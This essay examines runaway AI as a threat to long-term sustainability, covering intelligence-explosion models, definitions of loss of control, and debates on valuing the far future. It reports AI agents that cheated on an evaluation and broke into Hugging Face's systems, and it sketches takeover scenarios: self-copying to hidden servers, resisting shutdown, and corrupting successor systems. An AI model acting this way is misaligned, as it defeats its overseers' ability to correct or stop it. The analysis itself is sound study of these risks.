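# Runaway AI and the long-term future: how the risk is argued and how it differs from near-term harms

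## What runaway AI means and why it is called a sustainability problem

Runaway AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a group of them, whose capability or actions escape human control and which in effect takes over the world. Nobody has built one. Some researchers argue that one could emerge if AI became good enough at AI research to build improved versions of itself, and that the result could be human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They treat this as a sustainability problem because sustainability basically means the ability to continue over time, and such a takeover could stop most of what people value from continuing.

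The worry about runaway AI is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician Irving John Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

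The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spells out a step that Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he describes a process in which one system creates a better one, which creates a third, and each is also better at creating the next. Ord, like other recent writers, calls this loop recursive self-improvement.

The paper that started this argument contained little warning. Good opened it with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He called that machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The risk argument is about what happens if that condition fails, yet quotations can easily leave it out. A web page of excerpts, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* paper, ends the sentence at "make". Good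 also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is a fair reason to distrust predicted dates in this field, though it doesn't count against the proposed mechanism.

Owe and Baum (2021) quote the line, including its condition, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that brings Good's machine into the debate on sustainability. They describe three roles for very advanced AI. It could help against other threats to civilisation, such as global warming and pandemics. It could be a threat itself, above all in runaway scenarios. It could also be a means of expanding into space, which matters to them because the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and anything that is to last longer will have to live elsewhere.

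The first two roles conflict. Developing AI slowly and carefully makes a safe system more likely, but it also delays any help that system could give against the other threats. Owe and Baum's partial solution is to address those threats by other means, including existing AI, which would allow more time for careful development. They give runaway AI itself only one sentence and do not explain how an AI would take over the world or why the takeover would last, so that part of the argument has to come from other writers.

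### The terms

Owe and Baum use "long-term AI" to mean AI much more capable than today's, whenever it arrives. A system that could run all of a country's research laboratories without human help would be long-term AI even if it appeared next year. It would be runaway AI if it then resisted shutdown, took over the power grid and the banks, and left governments unable to act against it.

Near-term harm is damage that existing AI, or AI much like it, causes or could soon cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes an example. Researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

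Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Making a system more competent helps if it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make things worse if its actions consistently add up to progress towards the wrong goal. A United Nations panel of scientists drew this distinction between mistakes and misalignment in a September 2026 brief, quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel's example came from a test that summer of AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own) at the AI company OpenAI. The agents set about cheating on the evaluation, a goal that no developer had given them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

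Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down important AI systems. A simple example would be an agent that had copied itself on to servers its developers could not find. Definitions differ on how lasting the loss must be. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, the systems must operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

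Whether an event counts as runaway AI depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that the summer's incident had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The incident does not meet the stricter definition because people halted it, but it comes close to meeting the panel's looser one. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as reassuring.

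Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature defines loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably reach them. This lets them distinguish losing control of an AI from losing control of the outcomes people care about, such as a steady supply of food. Other writers tend to treat the two as one. Enough disruption can cause the second loss even if no AI gains control of anything. The definition is very broad and covers much that has nothing to do with a takeover, since by their own account the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. It is still a useful check on the assumption that obedient machines guarantee that people get what they want.

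### Speed, control and permanence

The popular story of runaway AI combines three events, each of which can happen without the other two: fast self-improvement, loss of control and existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, counts lasting disempowerment and collapse without recovery alongside extinction, and treats loss of control as one pathway to such outcomes.

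Self-improvement can stay under human supervision. Ord uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the research, with a little help from AI, to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon diminish. Even for a strong loop, he lists restrictions that companies or legislators could impose, such as careful monitoring, a limit on how much capability may rise per month, and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. It is unclear whether such limits would hold under commercial pressure. If they did, the world would get very capable AI quickly and keep it under human control, which is roughly what Good hoped for.

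Loss of control does not require an AI to improve itself or design a successor. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts cases into adversarial ones, in which an advanced AI seeks to undermine human control, and accidental ones. Accidental cases include a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off. They also include groups of AI agents that compete for energy or money faster than people can intervene.

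Nor does the damage have to be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, with severity on one axis and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) on the other, and drew three degrees from it:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
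- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. The bigger problem is that, at the top of the scale, they include catastrophe in the definition of loss of control, which again merges two of the three events. This leaves out a world in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain control. They set disempowerment aside as too uncertain for their method, but it is one of the most important cases for an argument about the distant future.

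Existential catastrophe can also happen without runaway AI. A nuclear war could cause one with no AI involved, and an AI could contribute to one while following instructions perfectly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If a group used such help to start a pandemic that civilisation did not survive, the group would have had full control of its AI throughout, and the AI need not have improved itself.

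Writers merge the three for an understandable reason, which is that each can make the next more likely. Ord gives several ways in which self-improvement could endanger control:

- It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond.
- A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.
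- Larger jumps between one release and the next would take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of middling power.
- A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could find that its lead had become overwhelming.

These are all claims about likelihood. Someone who expects self-improvement to be slow has good reason to lower their estimate of the danger, but no reason yet to put it at zero.

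### The argument in four premises

The case for treating runaway AI as a threat to long-term sustainability then comes down to this:

1. The distant future matters greatly.
2. AI could become far more capable than it is now, perhaps quickly.
3. People could lose control of it.
4. The damage could be permanent.

If all four hold, preventing runaway AI belongs among the main tasks of anyone who cares about long-term sustainability.

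Premise 1 is a claim about ethics. Owe and Baum base it on a principle of equality across time, by which a person has the same intrinsic value in the year 2021 as in the year 22021. The other three premises are claims about what could happen, and each depends on the ones before it. The probability that all three are true is the probability of premise 2, times that of premise 3 given 2, times that of premise 4 given both. Hypothetical odds of 50% at each step would give a one-in-eight chance overall. The argument then multiplies this probability by the very large stake from premise 1, so it can hold even when the probability is low. That also warrants some suspicion, because with a large enough stake, almost any chance above zero will seem to outweigh everything else.

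The argument depends on some premises more than others. Someone could reject the first and still fear runaway AI, since its victims might well be people alive now, but they would have to give up the claim about sustainability on the longest time scale. The words "perhaps quickly" in premise 2 are also optional. Fast progress leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, but slow progress may eventually reach the same capability. Premise 4 is much harder to do without, because a loss of control that people reversed after ten years could be a terrible disaster and yet might barely change the prospects for the next million years.

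In late 2026, leading AI systems write working software and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do, and agents carry out multistep tasks with limited human oversight. AI companies already use such systems to help write the code for new ones, though they still need people for the research.

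## What should be sustained, for how long, and why

Most modern uses of the word "sustainable" go back to *Our Common Future*, a 1987 United Nations report by the World Commission on Environment and Development. The commission defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". People call this the Brundtland definition, after the commission's chair, the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission attached two ideas to it. The first was need, above all the essential needs of the world's poor, which were to have "overriding priority". The second was that the state of technology and social organisation limits how far the environment can meet present and future needs.

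The definition does not specify how many future generations count. This matters because a policy that carries people through the next three generations might do nothing for the three-hundredth. Owe and Baum think anyone who uses the word should answer four questions: what should be able to continue, why, for how long, and how much effort to put into it.

Something may be worth sustaining because it is valuable for its own sake or because it is useful for something else. In Owe and Baum's example, sunlight is useful because it can produce electricity, electricity because it can run AI systems, and AI systems because they can help people enjoy their lives. The enjoyable lives may be good for their own sake. The distinction often makes no practical difference, since cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, helps both people and ecosystems. But it matters for a rare species whose disappearance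 would barely affect anyone, because the main reason to save that species is that it has value of its own.

### How writers on AI have used the word

Owe and Baum checked how far earlier work on AI answered their questions, starting with a published collection of 84 sets of AI ethics principles. They found that 11 sets mentioned sustainability. Seven of these referred to the environment, three to making the AI system itself last, and one to social development. Two of the 11 mentioned future generations, and the other nine gave no time scale. Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, say that 14 sets mentioned sustainability, the figure given in the original collection. Owe and Baum could trace only 12 of those 14, and judged that one did not cover sustainability.

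For the research literature, they ran two Google Scholar searches in September 2021 and went through the first ten pages of results from each. After removing duplicates, off-topic papers and papers they could not open, they had 82 publications. Of these, 66 concerned environmental sustainability, including AI's electricity use. Fifty-six of the 82 treated only humans as valuable for their own sake, 10 extended that value to nonhumans, and 16 were too ambiguous to classify. Seventy-four gave no time scale. Of the other eight, seven referred to "future generations" and one covered the years 1990 to 2028. None of the 82 stated how much effort sustainability deserves.

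Owe and Baum classified most of these papers from the abstract, the introduction and a skim of the rest, and the search is now five years old, so the exact proportions are a poor guide to current work. But the missing time scales still show that most of these writers had not considered the distant future, and hardly any had considered it and decided against it.

### Equal value across time

Owe and Baum argue that what is worth sustaining should be sustained for as long as possible. They base this on the principle of equality across time, which they support with the veil of ignorance thought experiment. If you had to choose rules for how people in each century treat those in others, without knowing which century you would live in, you would have no reason to favour the twenty-first. You would also object to a rule that let people in one century use up what everyone in later centuries needs.

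This is a good argument against harming people in the year 22021 for the convenience of people today, but it is less clear that it covers extinction. The thought experiment assumes that you will live at some time, whereas after extinction there would be nobody in 22021 to treat unfairly. To count the missing people as a loss, you also have to believe that it is good for worthwhile lives to come into existence, or that something else of value would end with humanity. Owe and Baum make this stronger claim when they write of the distant future's "astronomically large opportunities for advancing intrinsic value". Many people who accept the argument about harm will hesitate over this claim.

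Owe and Baum argue that humans cannot be the only things with value of their own, because humans are animals, and other animals also have a drive to live and can feel pleasure and pain. They allow that a human life may matter more than a spider's, because it can be longer and richer, but they see no sound reason to give every nonhuman a value of zero. They disagree with each other about which nonhumans qualify. Their later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* (Baum and Owe, 2023), points out that each natural candidate (sentient animals, living organisms, species, ecosystems) may have an artificial counterpart, which leaves open whether some AI systems could be worth sustaining too.

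The argument for settling space follows from these two principles. If the distant future counts, so does the period after Earth becomes uninhabitable, and only a technological civilisation could take anything from Earth to a new home before then. This gives people who care about whales or forests a reason to care about human civilisation, because without it whales and forests would die out by then. Another intelligent species might evolve in time to move them, but Nick Bostrom considers this very far from certain in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

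However, the two outlooks agree only about the very end. If humanity died out next century, ecosystems might do well without it for hundreds of millions of years, and someone who values ecosystems for their own sake could reasonably weigh that against what those ecosystems would lose later.

Humanity has a billion years to move beyond Earth, so the move is not urgent. Owe and Baum advise the present generation to keep civilisation intact so that a later one can make it. Runaway AI matters here because, like pandemics and nuclear war, it could destroy civilisation first.

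### A minimum, or the best possible future

Sustaining something means keeping it going in at least some minimal form. Owe and Baum contrast this with optimisation, or making the future as good as it can be. They quote a warning that the Brundtland rule could lead to "a society living forever at a minimum subsistence level of consumption". Such a society would satisfy the rule by providing food, clothing and shelter for every generation, but it would waste an enormous opportunity. Owe and Baum treat sustainability as the minimum standard and prefer optimisation.

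Bostrom goes further and counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had, as an existential catastrophe. The subsistence society is therefore a catastrophe by his definition, even though it is sustainable in Brundtland's sense. He thinks people should aim for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state, and compares humanity to a rocket in mid-flight. The rocket could burn less fuel and hover, which would let it stay in its current state a little longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while and reach space, where it can coast almost indefinitely.

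The analogy is helpful, but it assumes that humanity is already in the air and cannot land, which a critic would dispute. If people can live stably and fairly comfortably on Earth for a very long time, hovering is not so foolish.

The two goals often require the same things, such as enough resources and protection against pandemics and nuclear war. An AI that killed everyone would defeat both. They differ over a takeover that left people alive and comfortable but permanently without power, which might meet the minimum but lose most of what an optimiser hopes for. They also differ on space, since sustaining life requires only a small settlement at some point, while optimising requires expansion sooner and on a larger scale. Even then, Bostrom sees little reason to rush, because he thinks how well humanity eventually uses the resources it can reach matters more than a "brief" delay of several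 million years.

Optimisation also requires someone to decide which future is best. *Democratising Risk* raises this as a challenge for existential risk research, because the field is small, its scholars hope to change the course of global society, and people want very different futures. A minimum standard is easier to agree on, which is one reason to rest the case against runaway AI on that standard alone.

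### Counting the lives at stake

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the deaths of the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

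Bostrom quantifies this. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are possible. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. The total is far larger if people settle space. His lower estimate for biological humans in the reachable universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years of life.

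From this he derives "maxipok", a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is only a rule of thumb because, as he acknowledges, there are other moral ends, and because nobody has settled how to reason about extremely small chances of extremely large gains.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He thinks this level of risk cannot last, because humanity will either learn to manage its technology or destroy itself with it. A large risk this century and a vast future beyond it seem to make a very strong case for acting now.

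Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century, and that this could go on for a billion years. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so the future could contain 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Suppose also that a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million, say from 10% to 9.9999%. That change is too small to detect, but one millionth of 10<sup>17</sup> is 10<sup>11</sup>, so the measure saves 100 billion lives in expectation, ten times the number of people who live in a century.

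### Thorstad's objection: the risk comes back

The example assumes that once humanity survives this century, it is safe for the rest of the billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, instead supposes that every later century also carries a 10% chance of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it then has a 90% chance of getting through the next one, an 81% chance of getting through the one after that, and so on. The expected number of centuries is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The future would then contain 100 billion expected lives, and one millionth of that is 100,000, so the same safety measure would have only a millionth of the value it had in the original example.

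If a century is worth *v* and the risk in each century is *r*, then lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. The same reduction is therefore worth less when *r* is higher, because a permanently higher risk leaves less of a future to save. This part of Thorstad's argument is surprising because people who think the world is very dangerous usually take that as a reason to spend more on preventing extinction.

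Thorstad tries several ways to recover the large estimates of value while keeping the risk at 20% a century. Later centuries might be more valuable, since they could hold more people with better lives. But even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth (from 20% to 18%) is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. A measure taken now might also lower the risk in every future century. If it cut the risk by a tenth in every century and value did not grow, it would be worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

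The "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, does rescue them. According to this hypothesis, risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology faster than the wisdom to handle it, and risk will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. The table applies different versions of the hypothesis to the example.

| Risk of extinction after this century | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut now |
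|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 100 billion |
| 10% for one more century, then none | 90 billion |
| 10% for one more century, then 0.01% a century | 90 million |
| 10% for 100 more centuries, then none | about 2.8 million |
| 10% in every century | 100,000 |

The danger has to end soon, and what follows has to be extremely safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time left.

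Ord hopes that humanity will grow up, as a person does, and acquire virtues such as patience and unity, which might bring the danger to an end soon. Thorstad finds this explanation lacking in detail. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting all countries into a single actor would multiply the number of people that either government has to care about by less than seven. For the hypothesis that the danger will end soon to hold, risk would have to fall by far more than that change could plausibly achieve.

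He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so a rational society would shift its spending towards safety until the risk fell almost to zero. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that a society allocates its resources optimally, but countries have good reason to let others pay for global safety.

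A third possibility is that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example if civilisation came under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for one paper. It is probably the most important case for runaway AI. If the arrival of very capable AI is a single transition, after which a well-designed system helps to prevent pandemics and wars, then getting that transition right could be worth something near the top of the table. If every new generation of AI brings a new chance of disaster, the value is closer to the bottom row. Owe and Baum discuss a related proposal for an AI "nanny" that would protect humanity while people decided what to do next, and warn that a badly designed nanny could itself cause a catastrophe.

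Nobody knows the level of future risk, and this uncertainty strengthens the other side's case. The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which Bostrom converts to 9.5% a century, close to the figure in the example. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the *Review*'s figure is too high by a factor of at least ten. If risks of 10% and 1% a century seem equally likely, the expected future is 55 centuries, the average of 10 and 100. A risk halfway between the two would give only 18. The 1% case makes up most of the average because its expected future is ten times as long.

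The same reply quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to say that humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Even a 1% chance that the centuries after this one will be safe brings the example back up to a billion lives. But a calculation deserves some distrust when more than 99.9% of its answer comes from a 1% guess. Thorstad's argument shows that the astronomical figures depend on a forecast about the safety of later centuries, which ethics cannot supply. It doesn't prove that preventing extinction is unimportant, and he accepts that it may be valuable. A second paper of his, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that correcting three common errors could lower that value enough to threaten the moral case itself.

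### Discounting, future people and ignorance

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. Some reasons for this are uncontroversial, such as that money can earn interest and that people who will be richer gain less from an extra pound. The dispute is over whether a life should count for less purely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, or about 21,000 deaths in 1,000 years. It is hard to think of a way to justify this to the people who would live then, and Owe and Baum's principle of equality rules it out.

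Rejecting this kind of discounting still doesn't justify counting the full 100 billion lives. A constant chance of extinction has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, since a century that may never happen counts for less in expectation. This is why the *Stern Review* could use its 0.1% extinction risk as a discount rate. Thorstad's objection is therefore harder to dismiss than the traditional one, because even someone who values every future person equally may give the far future little weight.

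A different objection is that morality concerns only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, failing to create someone harms nobody, so the calculation should leave out the 10<sup>17</sup> lives and count only the people who would die in the catastrophe. In the example, with 10 billion people this century, the safety measure would still save up to 10,000 lives. That might justify a good deal of spending, but it would have to be weighed against other ways of saving lives.

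Bostrom replies that some reasons to avoid extinction do not depend on adding up future lives. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project that includes science, justice, the arts and their hopes for their grandchildren. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited. These reasons seem to matter to most people, including many who are unmoved by large numbers. They support a strong concern for humanity's survival, but they don't obviously make it outrank everything else, because loyalty does not grow in proportion to the number of people who might be born.

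Effects this far ahead are also hard to predict. Nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted how their actions would affect the present, and a million years is a thousand times longer. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce risk would last, or leave successors, over such periods. Extinction is a partial exception, because its effects would continue without an institution to sustain them. If humanity dies out this century, we can predict that there will be no people in the million years that follow.

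It is much harder to know which actions make extinction less likely. For example, Ord and others advise against developing a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth, because military or mining uses of it would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than the system would be to stop one. AI safety work could have similar side effects.

People might also be wrong about what makes a future good. Bostrom treats this as a reason to avoid catastrophe, since a surviving humanity with better judgement could find out and change course. His argument works well as a reason to prevent extinction, which removes every option, but it is less useful for choosing between futures in which people survive.

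### Does "sustainable" just mean "good"?

Some critics think the word "sustainability" has been stretched too far to be useful. Owe and Baum quote the complaint that it has become "equivalent to 'good' and thus devoid of any specific meaning", and they found the same problem in work on AI. One publication in their sample presented a long review of AI ethics as a review of sustainable AI. Bolte and colleagues examined a German report that proposes 13 criteria for sustainable AI, including non-discrimination, data protection and working conditions. They ask how sustainable AI differs from the "trustworthy AI" that the European Commission's experts had already described, if all the criteria aim at human flourishing. They still think the concept could be worth saving, as a property of whole systems rather than of single products.

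The complaint could also apply to runaway AI, since "sustainability" is a popular word and an unfamiliar cause might benefit from using it. Owe and Baum's test is whether something affects the ability to continue over time. Much of what is now called sustainability fails that test. Biased hiring software is unjust, but a society could go on using it for centuries, and some kinds of air pollution disperse too quickly to harm later generations. Human extinction clearly passes the test, so preventing it fits the literal meaning of "sustainability" better than much of the work now described that way.

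The case for reducing existential risk fits less well with the Brundtland Commission's position. The commission gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor, and wanted development that met those needs without depriving their descendants. Bostrom writes in his policy summary that a moral case can be made for ranking the reduction of existential risk strictly above every other global public good. One can accept all of the commission's 1987 definition of sustainable development and still reject that ranking.

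## How an intelligence explosion would work

The second premise of the argument is that AI could become far more capable than it is now, perhaps quickly. Good was too quick to conclude that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if AI did all AI research, progress could still slow, because each new idea might be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

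*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Bengio, his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. They think the evidence, though preliminary, suggests that such an explosion is possible.

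### Round the loop

Suppose a company's AI can do AI research as well as its human staff, and the company runs a thousand copies of it. The copies discover how to run the same system on half the computing power. The company can now run two thousand copies on the machines it already owns, and the larger group should find the next improvement sooner. An improvement that made each copy a better researcher would have a similar effect.

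Older technologies have had feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think the AI loop could cover more of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks from people, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research.

The loop can run through hardware or through software, which includes training methods, data and code. Some past software gains were mundane. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. The software loop is faster because a company that has trained a better system can use it for research almost immediately. A better chip design is no use until someone manufactures the chips, and making many more of them may require new factories, which take years to build.

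In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. If software improvements were too weak to cause an explosion alone, they might still cause one when combined with improvements in chip technology. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because that loop could start first, and they assume that the amount of compute stays roughly constant.

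### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies currently employ.

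The number of tokens in a researcher's day could easily be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated 7 million workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

Chan and colleagues' figure also assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of serving customers. Even a tenth of the capacity would provide 2 million researchers.

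A more serious doubt is whether 20 million copies could do as much useful work as 20 million people. The economist Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide the work among so many researchers, coordinate them and combine their results. But whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the workforce grows after the first day, not on its initial size.

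### The equation

To model that growth, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>

- *A* is the quality of the software. The simplest measure is efficiency, so that *A* doubles when the same task needs half as much compute.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is the amount of effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
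- λ (lambda) measures the value of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they achieve less than that, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time *A* doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

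With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, percentage growth falls as *A* rises. A company can prevent this for a while by hiring more people. Full automation changes the situation because the software then supplies the researchers. If *A* doubles, the company can run twice as many of them, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

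where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*<sup>λ</sup>. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *cA*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio *r* is the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times that software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, a doubling of effort produces one and a half doublings of quality. Since quality now supplies the effort, the loop gets back more than it put in and speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

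The step from *A* to *E* is less secure than the algebra. It holds exactly if *A* measures how cheaply a system runs, because halving the running cost doubles the number of copies. But researchers have mostly measured how cheaply a developer can *train* a system of a given ability, and gains of that kind lead to better systems rather than more of them. For these gains, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable.

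Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli similarly objects that if enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, but the mistake may make the model too conservative, because real systems could also use their research time to become more intelligent. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound.

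### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before it.

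They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. For growth to become ten times faster, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the periods together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

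By then, an amount of progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares this with two hypothetical cases. Both keep β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, but λ is 1.01 in one and 0.81 in the other.

| Time taken, in months | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
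| Sixth doubling | 1.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine doublings | 17 | 41 | 75 |

When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The software keeps improving, but the ninth doubling takes more than a year. Ho and Whitfill say a loop like this "fizzles out".

A loop that dies out could still produce a few years of rapid progress. All three columns start at today's pace, but replacing thousands of researchers with millions would presumably speed up the first doubling too. If automation multiplied effective research labour by ten overnight and *r* were 0.8, progress would at first be about 6.5 times as fast as before, and *A* would double about 13 times before growth fell back to its old rate. Those doublings would take just over two years, compared with five years at the old pace. So *r* determines whether acceleration can continue on its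 own, but a value below 1 does not show that society would have time to adapt.

### Infinity in 19 months

If each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate that Chan and colleagues' numbers lead to infinite software quality after 19.00 months. The total is the length of the first doubling, about 4.5 months, divided by 1 − 0.76, which gives 18.75 months with these rounded figures. The 40th doubling would take about five minutes and leave the software about a trillion times better than at the start.

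This cannot happen, because nobody can test an idea, build it into a new system and put it to work in five minutes. Any fixed minimum time for a round of the loop removes the infinity from the equations. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. Some problems have to be solved in order, hardware can only run so fast, and *r* must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

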